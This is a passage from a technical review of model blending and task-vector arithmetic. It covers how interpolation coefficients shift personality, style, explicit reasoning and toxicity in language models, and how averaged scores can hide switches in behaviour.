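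In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues showing a high or low level of one of the Big Five traits, with 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten conditions. They subtracted the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights to get ten task vectors, then added each vector back to the original weights, scaled by 20 values of λ from 0.1 to 2.0. Each resulting model answered a 44-item questionnaire in the form of an interview, and a GPT model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

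The correlation between λ and the score was above 0.9. This is good evidence that the score rises with λ, but it can't establish that personality changes in proportion to λ. The second invented curve has a correlation of 0.92, yet it covers only a tenth of its range by λ = 0.5.

The scores at λ = 1 show how unequal the steps can be:

| Trait | Low vector added | Original model | High vector added |
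|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | 3.65 | 4.89 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 | 4.24 | 4.69 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 | 2.57 | 4.38 |

Adding the low vector reduces agreeableness by 2.91 points, while adding the high vector raises it by only 0.45. For neuroticism, the high vector has the larger effect. A curve plotted with negative numbers for the low vector and positive numbers for the high one would therefore bend sharply at zero. The two vectors also point in separate directions, so these models do not lie on a single line in weight space, unlike blends of two endpoints.

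### When the measure runs out of range

A plateau can come from the scoring method, because the S-shaped function that converts a classifier's unbounded raw score to a probability flattens near 0 and 1. If the raw score rises steadily from −1 to 7 as λ goes from 0 to 1, the probability reaches 0.95 by λ = 0.5 and gains less than 0.05 after that. The trait then seems to stop changing halfway, although the text keeps changing in the direction the classifier measures. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis reported probabilities, so the plateaus for sentiment and humour could have this cause, or the text might have stopped changing. Plotting the raw scores, or asking people to compare pairs of passages from the flat region, would help to show which explanation is right.

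The humour classifier may also be unreliable because it was trained on image captions but was used to score stories. Jokes in stories may look nothing like jokes in captions, so the classifier could miss changes that a reader would notice.

Questionnaire scales also have limits. The high-openness model already averages 5.00, the maximum, so a larger λ cannot raise its score. *Persona Cartography* had a similar problem with openness, which started close to the top of the judge's scale. In Sun and colleagues' results, agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 across all values of λ. The scores at λ = 1 were already 1.33 and 4.69, so increasing λ to 2 can have moved them by only about 0.2 points at either end.

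The models' writing still seemed to become more extreme. At λ = 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it reach its goal. At λ = 2, it wrote, "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game." These are single examples, but Sun and colleagues also analysed word use in the models' self-descriptions and found that features associated with each trait became more pronounced as λ increased. A model's behaviour may therefore keep changing after its questionnaire score levels off.

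Counting words or syllables avoids this kind of ceiling, which is one reason Wang and colleagues' results for word difficulty are convincing. They measured difficulty by the average number of syllables per word, and the score stayed close to a straight line. Counts can still have a floor, as their results for length show. Their concise model wrote an average of 39 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of a word), and their verbose model wrote 203. A straight line through those points reaches zero at λ = −0.24 and predicts −43 tokens at λ = −0.5. The curve for length must therefore bend below λ = 0, which probably accounts for some of its larger error.

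### Endpoints that differ in more than one way

Blending changes everything that differs between the two endpoints, including things the experimenter did not mean to change. In Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis's experiment, this is most worrying for simplicity, because the endpoint models for that trait were trained on two unrelated text collections, and the classifier that measures it was trained on the same two. In their sample continuations of a story about finding a rip in time, the simplicity model describes a bleeding sun in an ugly sky at λ = 0, and some kids running off to play in the forest at λ = 0.7. The second passage is simpler, but it is also about children playing, and a classifier trained on children's stories could give it a higher simplicity score for either reason.

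For the other four styles, each pair of endpoints came from a single collection, so large differences in subject are less likely. They are still possible because people may be ruder about some subjects than others.

Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting both answers to the same instruction. For every chat style except length, they also asked GPT-4o-mini to keep the content and word count the same. Word difficulty still rose almost linearly, so the straight line for simplicity on Llama-2-7B may not be just an effect of subject matter.

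Even paired answers can differ in several ways. The table compares the polite and rude endpoints on all five of Wang and colleagues' measures. The last column shows each change divided by the change between the endpoints designed for that measure.

| Measure | Polite endpoint | Rude endpoint | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness, 0 to 3 | 1.85 | 2.07 | 100% |
| Negative sentiment, 0 to 4 | 1.89 | 2.54 | 52% |
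| Syllables per word | 1.55 | 1.30 | −49% |
| Sentence complexity | 2.63 | 2.69 | 3% |
| Length in tokens | 40.1 | 39.7 | 0% |

Increasing λ to move from the polite model to the rude one also makes the text more negative, by about half as much as moving from the positive model to the negative one. The words get shorter too, by about half the difference in word length between the models trained for easy and difficult vocabulary. These side effects may be partly unavoidable, because people often express rudeness through negative remarks and blunt vocabulary.

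The raw rudeness score changes by only 0.22. The classifier rates both endpoints close to 2, which means neutral on this scale. GPT-4o-mini's rude answers contain phrases such as "so get it right", so the classifier may be missing much of the rudeness. Wang and colleagues rescale this small difference to run from 0 to 1, which makes any noise in the score look larger.

A different problem with the ten personality vectors is that they share a large component. Their cosine similarities are all above 0.3 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular), even though half of the vectors should have the opposite effect to the other half. Sun and colleagues suggest that each vector also contains general habits of conversation and emotional expression learned from the dialogues.

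This shared component shows up when they subtract the vectors. Subtracting a low-trait vector should raise the trait, and their text says that it did. Their table shows the opposite for all five traits:

| Trait | Low vector subtracted | Original model | Low vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.44 | 4.24 | 2.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.22 | 3.65 | 2.02 |
| Extraversion | 2.75 | 2.80 | 1.95 |
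| Agreeableness | 3.60 | 4.24 | 1.33 |
| Neuroticism | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.20 |

For every trait, the original model scores higher than the models on either side of it, so the curve from λ = −1 to λ = 1 is not monotonic. After subtraction, the models gave answers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which the grader may have scored low on any trait. A contrast vector made from the high and low models would cancel much of the component they share.

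### Whether the blends still write well

A higher trait score is of little use if the text becomes incoherent. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Because this test text was fixed, the measurement avoids the problem Rofin and colleagues had with repetitive output. The blends' perplexity was either between the two endpoint values or lower than both. The stories the blends wrote were also about as varied in words and phrases as those the endpoints wrote.

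For many of the styles, the trends in the scores continued some distance past the endpoints. Perplexity began to rise sharply near λ = −1 and λ = 2, and the style scores changed unpredictably farther out.

Simple geometry helps to explain both results. Suppose the two adapters' updates have the same length and are perpendicular. The distance from the original model, in units of one update, is then

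√(λ² + (1 − λ)²)

A blend's distance from the original model, as a multiple of an endpoint's distance, is 1 at both endpoints, 0.71 halfway between them, and 2.24 at λ = −1 and λ = 2. Blends between the endpoints are therefore closer to the original model than either endpoint is, and Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that this was generally true of their real adapters. This is consistent with the blends' low perplexity. On Qwen3-8B, for example, blends averaged 6.46, compared with 6.86 for the mixed-data models. The perplexities printed for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B are the same as each other for each of the four methods tested, which looks like a copying error.

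Wang and colleagues asked a separate language model to judge whether each answer properly addressed its instruction, regardless of style. Quality changed gradually over the whole range from λ = −0.5 to 1.5. It fell as answers became ruder, from 0.95 at the polite endpoint to 0.73 at the rude one. The rude training answers, written by GPT-4o-mini, had scored only 0.68, so the drop seems to come from the training data rather than the blending. On coding tasks, blends that wrote programs of moderate length passed more tests than either endpoint.

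Sun and colleagues report that models with a single personality vector followed instructions about equally well at every λ up to 2. This result is not directly comparable to the breakdown at λ = 2 on Llama-2-7B, because Sun and colleagues measure λ from the original model, so a value of 2 is two vector lengths away from it. The experiments also used different training data and tests of quality, so a safe limit from one is a poor guide to the other.

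### Blending several styles at once

Someone may want a story that is both simple and polite. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis combined up to five styles by giving each its own λ and a mixing weight w:

θ = θ₀ + Σ wᵢ[λᵢB₊ᵢA₊ᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)B₋ᵢA₋ᵢ]

The mixing weights add up to 1, so with five styles weighted equally, the model receives only a fifth of each style's update. Changing one style's λ therefore has a smaller effect than it would if that style were used alone. A larger mixing weight strengthens a style but leaves less weight for the others.

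Increasing one style's mixing weight, λ, raised that style's score and had a comparatively small effect on the others. Unwanted effects on other traits, known as entanglement, were clearest for humour and formality when the researchers mixed these two styles with simplicity. The endpoint models for other styles already scored high on humour or formality, so the most neutral text came from the middle of the mix. Scores behaved as expected until a correlated style's λ reached about 0.4 to 0.6.

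Most adapters for different styles had nearly perpendicular weight updates, which may explain why changing the strength of one style had so little effect on the others. The adapters for politeness and humour were an exception. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis note that some correlations between styles may be inherent in language. Polite text, for example, may usually be formal. If so, keeping the adapters perpendicular would not remove those correlations.

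To measure entanglement, researchers mixed two styles equally, held one at λ = 1 and varied the other. They added up how far the fixed style's score moved, then did the same for two methods that combine the outputs of several models. On Llama-2-7B, blending caused less entanglement than DExperts, which uses fine-tuned models, and about as much as model arithmetic, which uses prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, all three were comparable. Blending needs only one model to generate text, while the other methods need 11 for five styles.

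Personality was harder to combine. When Sun and colleagues added five personality vectors together, the average correlation between λ and the questionnaire scores was 0.58, compared with more than 0.9 for single vectors. Randomly removing half of each vector's entries and doubling the rest raised it to 0.65, but prompts reached 0.83. For word use, random removal did about as well as prompts (0.30 and 0.29), while plain addition reached 0.18. Instruction following also got worse when the coefficients added up to more than 2.

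### Using the vector on another model

A developer would save a lot of work if the same vector and coefficient worked on other models. Wang and colleagues added their contrast vectors to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had received much more training than the models that supplied the vectors. The table compares the resulting change in score per unit of λ with the change per unit in the original blends.

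| Style | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 123% | 38% |
| Word difficulty | 76% | 44% |
| Sentence complexity | 51% | 29% |
| Sentiment | 35% | not tested |
| Politeness | 69% | not tested |

One unit of λ lengthened answers by about 163 tokens in the original blends, 199 in the instruct model's chat answers and 61 in its mathematics answers. The last two figures come from the same weights, so the effect of λ depends heavily on the type of question even within one model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a neutral model has less room to move towards an extreme, and that extra length takes a different form in mathematics than in conversation. The vectors also worked on code and Chinese text, although the training answers were in English.

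Sun and colleagues added their personality vectors to role-playing, Korean, Chinese and image-reading models built on the same Llama model. They multiplied the personality vectors by 1.4 and each model's own task vector by only 0.6, which may weaken some of its specialised training. The extraversion score of a model playing Beethoven rose from 2.4 to 3.9. The effects were again uneven. In the Korean model, the high-extraversion vector raised the score from 3.15 to 4.44, while the low one reduced it only to 3.00. A developer would therefore have to measure the response curve again for each new model.

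### What an average can hide

Every curve discussed so far is an average over many prompts, so it can rise even when the trait weakens on some of them. For example, suppose that raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 increases politeness by 0.10 on 80 out of 100 prompts and reduces it by 0.15 on the other 20. The average still rises by 0.05.

One of Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis's printed examples may show this. For the story about the rip in time, the continuation at λ = 0 includes a question about who told the reader to quit, while the one at λ = 0.3 includes the phrase "a nobody jerk", which is arguably ruder. However, the model's word choice is partly random, so a second run could have produced the ruder continuation at λ = 0 instead.

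Their design gives reliable averages but too few continuations per prompt to measure individual prompts precisely. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of an average score between 0 and 1 is at most 0.016, small enough to detect a modest dip in the curve. For a single prompt with three continuations, it can be as large as 0.29. Reducing it to 0.05 for one prompt could take up to 100 continuations at every value of λ.

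Sun and colleagues used a questionnaire with only about nine questions for each trait and repeated it five times. An average of 3 could come from moderate answers throughout or from a mixture of extreme ones. The same ambiguity arises when blending a formal and an informal model.

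## When a smooth average hides a switch in behaviour

Explicit reasoning is a useful test case for blending because a program can count how often it occurs. A thinking model prints a marker between its reasoning and its answer, and an instruct model does not. Each answer from a blend of the two either contains the marker or doesn't, while accuracy and length can change by any amount. Comparing marker frequency, accuracy and length helps show whether a gradual rise in an average comes from gradual changes in individual answers.

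### Three stages between direct answers and long reasoning

In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) blended the instruct (λ = 0) and thinking (λ = 1) models of the Qwen3-4B family. They gave each blend 64 attempts at every problem in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 8 at every question in GPQA-Diamond, a science test.

| λ | AIME: answers with marker | AIME: accuracy | AIME: tokens | GPQA: answers with marker | GPQA: accuracy | GPQA: tokens |
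|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0% | 41.3% | 570 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 0% | 48.9% | 1,107 |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 4.0% | 61.3% | 5,634 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 66.4% | 64.5% | 7,548 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 99.7% | 66.2% | 8,769 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% | 66.2% | 8,427 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 99.9% | 65.8% | 9,114 |

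Wu and colleagues divide this range into three stages:

- **λ below 0.4.** The marker almost never appears, but the blends solve more problems at least once. On AIME, that share rises from 76.7 percent at λ = 0 to 90.0 percent at λ = 0.4, while average accuracy rises by only 9 points.
- **λ from 0.4 to 0.6.** The marker goes from rare to almost universal. Average accuracy on AIME rises by 15 points, though the share of problems solved at least once stays at 90.0 percent, so the blends mainly become more reliable on problems they could already solve.
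- **λ above 0.6.** Every answer contains explicit reasoning, and λ mostly changes its length. Accuracy on AIME stops improving at about λ = 0.8, but the answers keep getting longer.

The middle stage runs from λ = 0.5 to 0.8 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 0.4 to 0.8 for a Llama-3.1-8B pair. The switch also depends on the question. At λ = 0.6, the larger Qwen blend used the marker in 48 percent of its AIME answers and 90 percent of its GPQA answers.

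Checking for the marker can miss reasoning that is present. In one example, a user asks whether the model is smart and tells it to reply with one of three fixed phrases. The blend at λ = 0.4 began "Hmm, the user is asking me", reasoned for a long paragraph much as the thinking model did, and then printed a tool-call marker. A program that looks for the usual marker would count this as an answer without reasoning. Part of the jump between 0.4 and 0.6 may therefore be a change in how the reasoning ends.

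The prompt comes from IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. Accuracy on the test fell from 83.5 percent at λ = 0 to 68.8 percent at λ = 0.5, then recovered to 85.9 percent at λ = 0.6. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that limit the length of the answer. A wrong closing marker could also cause failures if the grading software removes reasoning only when it finds the correct marker.

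The science results also suggest that the marker and the benefits of reasoning appear at different values of λ. By λ = 0.4, GPQA accuracy had risen by 20.0 points of an eventual 24.5, and answers were ten times as long, but only 4 percent of them contained the marker. On the larger Qwen pair, going from λ = 0.5 to 0.6 raised the share of GPQA answers with the marker from 1.5 to 90.1 percent, but accuracy only from 69.8 to 70.3 percent.

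Wu and colleagues then blended only some parts of Qwen3-4B at λ = 0.8 and left the rest as in the instruct model. Blending the middle third of the layers produced the marker in 11 percent of AIME answers, and blending the last third produced it in 31 percent. Blending both thirds produced it in every answer, far more than the sum of the separate effects. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Leaving the feed-forward parts unblended cut the share of answers with the marker to 0.7 percent. Leaving the attention parts unblended barely changed that share but lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 71.5 percent, so whether the model visibly reasons and how well it reasons depend partly on different weights.

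*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines the steep part of the curve for the same Qwen pairs, increasing λ from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01 and repeating each test 20 times. For the larger pair, most of the gain came between 0.60 and 0.63 on AIME 2024, and between 0.61 and 0.65 on the harder AIME 2025. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three, accuracy began to improve substantially only around 0.69. The curve is therefore steep but has no visible break, and a coefficient chosen on easy problems may be too low for hard ones.

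The blends kept working even though the endpoints were unusually far apart. The difference between the two 4B models was 7.9 percent of the length of the instruct model's weight vector, compared with about 0.6 percent for two pairs of models that other researchers had merged successfully. But the blends sometimes mixed the two response styles or left stray reasoning markers in the text, which lowered their creative writing scores.

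### A switch inside a steady rise in accuracy

In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested blends of the same Qwen3-4B models on five sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to AIME.

| λ | Average accuracy | Answers with explicit thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% |
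| 1 | 88.2% | 100% |

The blend at λ = 0.5 thinks explicitly in about two thirds of its answers and skips it in the rest, although its average accuracy is nearly halfway between those at λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.7. If its thinking answers were as accurate as those at λ = 0.7 and its other answers as accurate as those at λ = 0.3, combining them in the measured proportions for each test would give an average accuracy of 85.8 percent. A straight line between the same two blends predicts 85.4 or 85.5 percent. The measured figure of 85.3 percent is close to both predictions, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the behaviour changes gradually or the blend mixes two kinds of answer.

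Answer length is more informative. The same calculation gives these predictions for λ = 0.5:

| Test | Answers with explicit thinking | Tokens predicted by a mixture | Tokens measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 83% | 1,080 | 1,084 |
| MATH-500 | 72% | 3,870 | 3,213 |
| AMC 2023 | 61% | 5,890 | 5,138 |
| AIME 2024 | 50% | 11,850 | 9,321 |
| AIME 2025 | 54% | 12,960 | 10,533 |

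On GSM8K, a mixture of two fixed kinds of answer predicts the average length almost exactly. On the other tests, answers were 13 to 21 percent shorter than predicted, so λ must also have changed the answers within at least one kind. The blend at 0.5 seems to combine a switch between the two kinds with a gradual change.

A blend can also score higher than both endpoints. At λ = 0.7, the blend's average accuracy was 1.7 points higher than the thinking model's, and it used about 27 percent fewer tokens. Most of the gain came from the two AIME tests, where the blend got 18 more answers right out of 480, so chance could account for some of it. Wu and colleagues used more attempts per problem and found almost identical AIME 2025 accuracy at λ = 0.8 and λ = 1, with 23 percent fewer tokens at 0.8. The evidence for shorter answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy. Absolute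 scores can't be compared directly between the two experiments, because the same thinking model scored 71.7 percent on AIME 2025 in one and 80.4 percent in the other.

The second pair Yang and colleagues tested was less orderly. They blended Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answers directly, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length. Average accuracy over the five tests rose at every step, from 34.6 to 52.0, 57.6, 66.2 and finally 67.3 percent. The results for AIME 2024 looked quite different:

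| λ | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens | AIME 2024: explicit thinking | GSM8K: explicit thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1,470 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 23.3% | 3,459 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 15,330 | 0% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 36.7% | 18,693 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 43.3% | 17,887 | 100% | 100% |

Between λ = 0.3 and 0.5, the AIME answers became more than four times as long without becoming more accurate, and none of them counted as explicit thinking. The blend may have started to reason at length and then repeated itself, or never closed its reasoning. At the same coefficient, most of the blend's answers to the arithmetic problems counted as explicit thinking.

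### What the proof of monotonicity assumes

Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy rises monotonically with λ, and they support this with several proofs. One starts from linear mode connectivity and puts a limit on the loss L at any point between the endpoints, where ε is a small allowance:

L(θ(λ)) ≤ max{L(θ₀), L(θ₁)} + ε

The inequality limits how high a blend's loss can be, but not how the loss changes below that limit. If the endpoints have losses of 2.0 and 1.8, blends with losses of 1.5, 1.9 and 1.6 all satisfy it, even though the loss falls, rises and falls again. Even a steadily changing loss would not show that a trait changes steadily. The proof also assumes that models fine-tuned from the same start share a low-loss region, which was not always true of Juneja and colleagues' BERT classifiers.

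A separate theorem about accuracy assumes that the thinking model is at least as likely as the instruct model to answer each question correctly. A blend's chance of a correct answer is expressed as a straight line between the endpoints plus a deviation, δ. If δ never changes faster, per unit of λ, than the average gap in accuracy between the endpoints, then average accuracy cannot fall as the blend moves towards the thinking model. The reasoning is valid, but the condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since it requires a curve so close to straight that it cannot turn downwards.

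The measurements for Qwen3-4B don't meet this condition. At λ = 0.7, the straight line between the endpoints gives 85.3 percent and the measured accuracy is 89.9, so the average deviation is 4.6 points. The deviation must return to zero at λ = 1, so it falls by about 15.5 points per unit of λ. The straight line rises by only 9.8, so accuracy drops between those two settings. Yang and colleagues describe accuracy as rising smoothly, but they are referring to λ from 0 to 0.9, which leaves out the thinking endpoint. The drop comes from so few answers that the true curve could still be monotonic, but neither the proof nor the table shows that it is.

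They also examined the model's internal activations at the thinking marker. The main direction of variation correlated with λ at 0.974, which they take as a sign of gradual change. Over the same range, the share of answers with explicit thinking went from none to all. A network's activations can therefore change smoothly even when its written output changes sharply.

### A separate coefficient for each question

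Since hard questions benefit more from reasoning, Yang and colleagues built a system called DAMI that picks λ for each question. One version trains a small model to rank coefficients, putting accuracy first and then preferring shorter answers. The other needs no training. It asks both endpoints for an immediate answer, measures their confidence (C₀ and C₁), and calculates

S = 1 − (C₀ + C₁)/2 + |C₀ − C₁|

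λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − 0.3)/0.3))

If both models are 95 percent confident, λ is 0.30. If the instruct model is 40 percent confident and the thinking model 70 percent, λ is 0.82.

On the Qwen3-4B pair, the trained version reached 91.6 percent average accuracy with 29 percent fewer tokens than the thinking model, and the confidence version reached 90.7 percent with 40 percent fewer. A fixed λ of 0.7 had already reached 89.9 percent with 27 percent fewer. The trained version used explicit thinking in 25 percent of its answers to school arithmetic and in more than 90 percent of its AIME answers, so much of what it does is turning explicit thinking on or off. *Outlier Matters* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the coefficient to the input, and varies it from layer to layer.

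### How a small change in λ becomes a switch

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an early word can commit the model to a style of answer. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), researchers found that a model's reasoning about arithmetic problems usually began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was longer on average. The difference remained when the researchers forced the model to start with each word in turn, so the word itself affected the length.

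The first word of a response can have a large effect. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025), starting with "To" made responses 5.4 times shorter on a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.3 times shorter on a 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on demanding tasks fell to 60 and 68 percent of its original level. Neither experiment used blended weights, but an example from Wu and colleagues fits the pattern. On a chemistry question, the thinking model began with "Okay", the blend at λ = 0.8 began with "First", and the blend at λ = 0.2 and the instruct model both began with "Let's".

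Blending could produce a switch by gradually changing the logits of such words, since the softmax turns a steady change in logits into an S-shaped change in probability. Wu and colleagues' results for IFEval look much like this. The share of answers with the closing marker was 1.6, 69.9 and 99.6 percent at λ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. In log-odds, these are −4.1, 0.8 and 5.5, which are almost evenly spaced. Three points are a weak test, but they match what a single yes-or-no choice would produce if its logit gap grew linearly with λ. Wu and colleagues call the jump a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as freezing, but the softmax may be enough to explain it. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise attributes some sudden jumps during training to the softmax.

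A small change in λ mostly affects the tokens a model is uncertain about. Adding 1 to a logit gap raises a 50 percent chance to 73 percent, while subtracting 1 lowers a 99.9 percent chance only to 99.7 percent. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), researchers measured how uncertain models were about each token of their reasoning. The models were nearly certain about most tokens, and the uncertain ones were often words that link one step to the next, such as "wait" and "however".

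In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forks, or tokens where an answer changes course, in text from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token, they swapped in other likely tokens and generated many new endings. In one answer about an actress, the correct name remained the most likely conclusion until the model wrote "Mia", after which a wrong name became the most likely. Any one fork was usually unlikely, but an answer contains many places where one could occur. Across seven tasks, the average chance of reaching the end without a major change of course ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

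The chance of seeing any behaviour that can occur in any sentence grows with the length of the answer in the same way. If each sentence independently has a chance p of showing the behaviour, it appears at least once in a share 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of answers with n sentences.

| Chance per sentence | Answers of 5 sentences | Answers of 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 33% |
| 2% | 10% | 55% |
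| 5% | 23% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 99% |

Suppose that increasing λ raises the chance that a sentence contains the behaviour from 1 to 5 percent. A reader of single sentences would hardly notice, but the share of 40-sentence answers that contain the behaviour would rise from a third to nearly nine tenths. A response curve can therefore be almost flat or very steep depending on whether the experimenter scores sentences or whole answers. If increasing λ also makes the answers longer, as it did on GPQA, the share rises further. These figures assume that sentences are independent, which real sentences are not. When one occurrence makes the next more likely, occurrences cluster, and fewer answers contain the behaviour for the same average rate per sentence.

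### Moderate answers or a mixture

An average politeness score of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, could come from at least four kinds of model:

| What the model does | Scores of sentences in one answer | Scores of repeated answers to one question | Average scores of different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes every sentence with moderate politeness | All near 0.5 | All near 0.5 | All near 0.5 |
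| Mixes polite and rude sentences in every answer | Near 0 or 1 | All near 0.5 | All near 0.5 |
| Is fully polite in a random half of its answers | All alike | Near 0 or 1 | All near 0.5 |
| Is fully polite on half of the questions | All alike | All alike | Near 0 or 1 |

Only the first model behaves as most people would expect at a setting of 0.5. With the last two, raising λ may increase the number of polite answers without changing how polite each one is.

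Telling these models apart requires asking each one the same question repeatedly. If a model is polite in a random half of its answers, five answers will all match in politeness about 6 percent of the time, and ten will only about 0.2 percent of the time.

Wu and colleagues' IFEval results cover 8 attempts at each prompt. At λ = 0.5, the blend's average accuracy was 68.8 percent, but it followed the instructions at least once on 93.0 percent of prompts. The thinking model scored only slightly higher on that second measure, 94.5 percent, though its average was much higher, at 86.6 percent. Many of the blend's failures were therefore on prompts it got right in other attempts, as would happen if it switched at random between ways of answering.

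The simplest check is to plot every score. Summaries such as the median and quartiles describe data with two peaks badly, as *The bixplot* (2025) points out in proposing a plot that shows the peaks separately. Researchers also use a bimodality coefficient, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) defines as

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient combines skewness, which measures how lopsided the scores are, with kurtosis, which measures how heavy their tails are. Values above 0.555 count as a sign of two peaks. A mix of only 0s and 1s gives exactly 1, and a bell curve gives 0.33. An exponential distribution, which has one peak and a long tail, gives 0.556, so lopsided trait scores can cross the threshold even when behaviour doesn't switch.

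Another method is to fit the scores with one bell curve and then with two, and check whether the second curve improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) applies this method to response times and cautions that two curves can fit better even when only one peak is visible. Two equally large groups with the same spread merge into a single hump if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. A noisy judging model widens both groups, which makes a mixture look more like a moderate trait.

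*MI-Distillation* (2026) blended instruct and reasoning models and converted each reasoning text into a list of numbers representing its content and style. On average, texts from nearby values of the blending coefficient λ were similar, and they shifted steadily from one endpoint to the other as λ changed. Each text may change gradually, but the average would also shift steadily if each text resembled one endpoint or the other and only the proportions changed with λ. Checking whether individual texts from the middle blends lie between the two endpoint groups or inside one of them would distinguish these explanations.

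## Subtracting a trait and going past the endpoints

Interpolation is of limited use to a developer who wants a trait weaker or stronger than it is in either endpoint model. The weights must then move past an endpoint, where the theory gives less reason to expect steady behaviour. Developers do this by subtracting a task vector that strengthens an unwanted trait, or by adding more of a vector that training has already added.

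### Subtracting toxicity from GPT-2

Subtraction, which papers call negation, starts by making the problem worse:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on text that shows the unwanted trait.
2. Calculate the task vector τ.
3. Subtract a multiple of τ from the original model, which gives θ₀ + λτ with λ below 0.
4. Test several values of λ and keep one that reduces the trait without doing too much damage.

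Subtracting a trait produces a model on the line through the original and fine-tuned models, on the far side of the original. Formulas in papers usually subtract a positive coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.6 there corresponds to λ = −0.6.

Ilharco and colleagues used this method in 2022 to make GPT-2 models less toxic. They trained on comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1 from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. To test each edited model, they generated 1,000 continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them with the toxicity classifier Detoxify. They tried values of λ from 0 to −1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest subtraction that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 points of the original model's.

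| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10 billion |

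Subtraction did better on all three measures than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. The random vector had the same length as τ in every layer but changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on the direction of τ. Gradient ascent runs training backwards to make the model worse at predicting toxic comments. The objective doesn't limit how much worse the model can get, and the model also lost the ability to predict ordinary text.

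The effect was weaker on smaller models. Ilharco and colleagues report that toxic outputs fell from 4.3 to 1.8 percent on GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 percent on GPT-2 Small. With 1,000 passages per model, the difference on GPT-2 Small has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it could be due to chance. Perplexity on that model rose by only 0.1, which suggests that the search stopped because it had reached λ = −1, and that a larger subtraction might have worked better.

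### Why subtracting is not the reverse of adding

Adding τ to GPT-2 Large raised the share of toxic outputs by 52 points, while subtracting τ lowered it by only 4. Much of this gap comes from measuring in percentage points, because the share started at 4.8 percent and couldn't fall by more than 4.8 points. Odds ratios have no such limit. Adding τ multiplied the odds of a toxic output by 26, and subtracting it divided them by 6. These figures still aren't strictly comparable, since the subtraction may have used less than the whole vector.

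There are also reasons to expect a difference when the coefficients are equal. The vector τ holds everything the model learned from the toxic comments, including their topics, length and informal grammar, and subtraction pushes the model away from all of these. A model that avoids writing anything like an online comment is not necessarily polite. Similarly, subtracting Sun and colleagues' low-trait vectors did not raise the traits. In *Persona Cartography*, however, multiplying the adapters' updates by a negative number inverted the traits the model expressed.

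Curvature is another cause. For any number z that the network calculates, adding the results for λ and −λ cancels the first-order term:

z(θ₀ + λτ) + z(θ₀ − λτ) − 2z(θ₀) = λ²τᵀHτ + …

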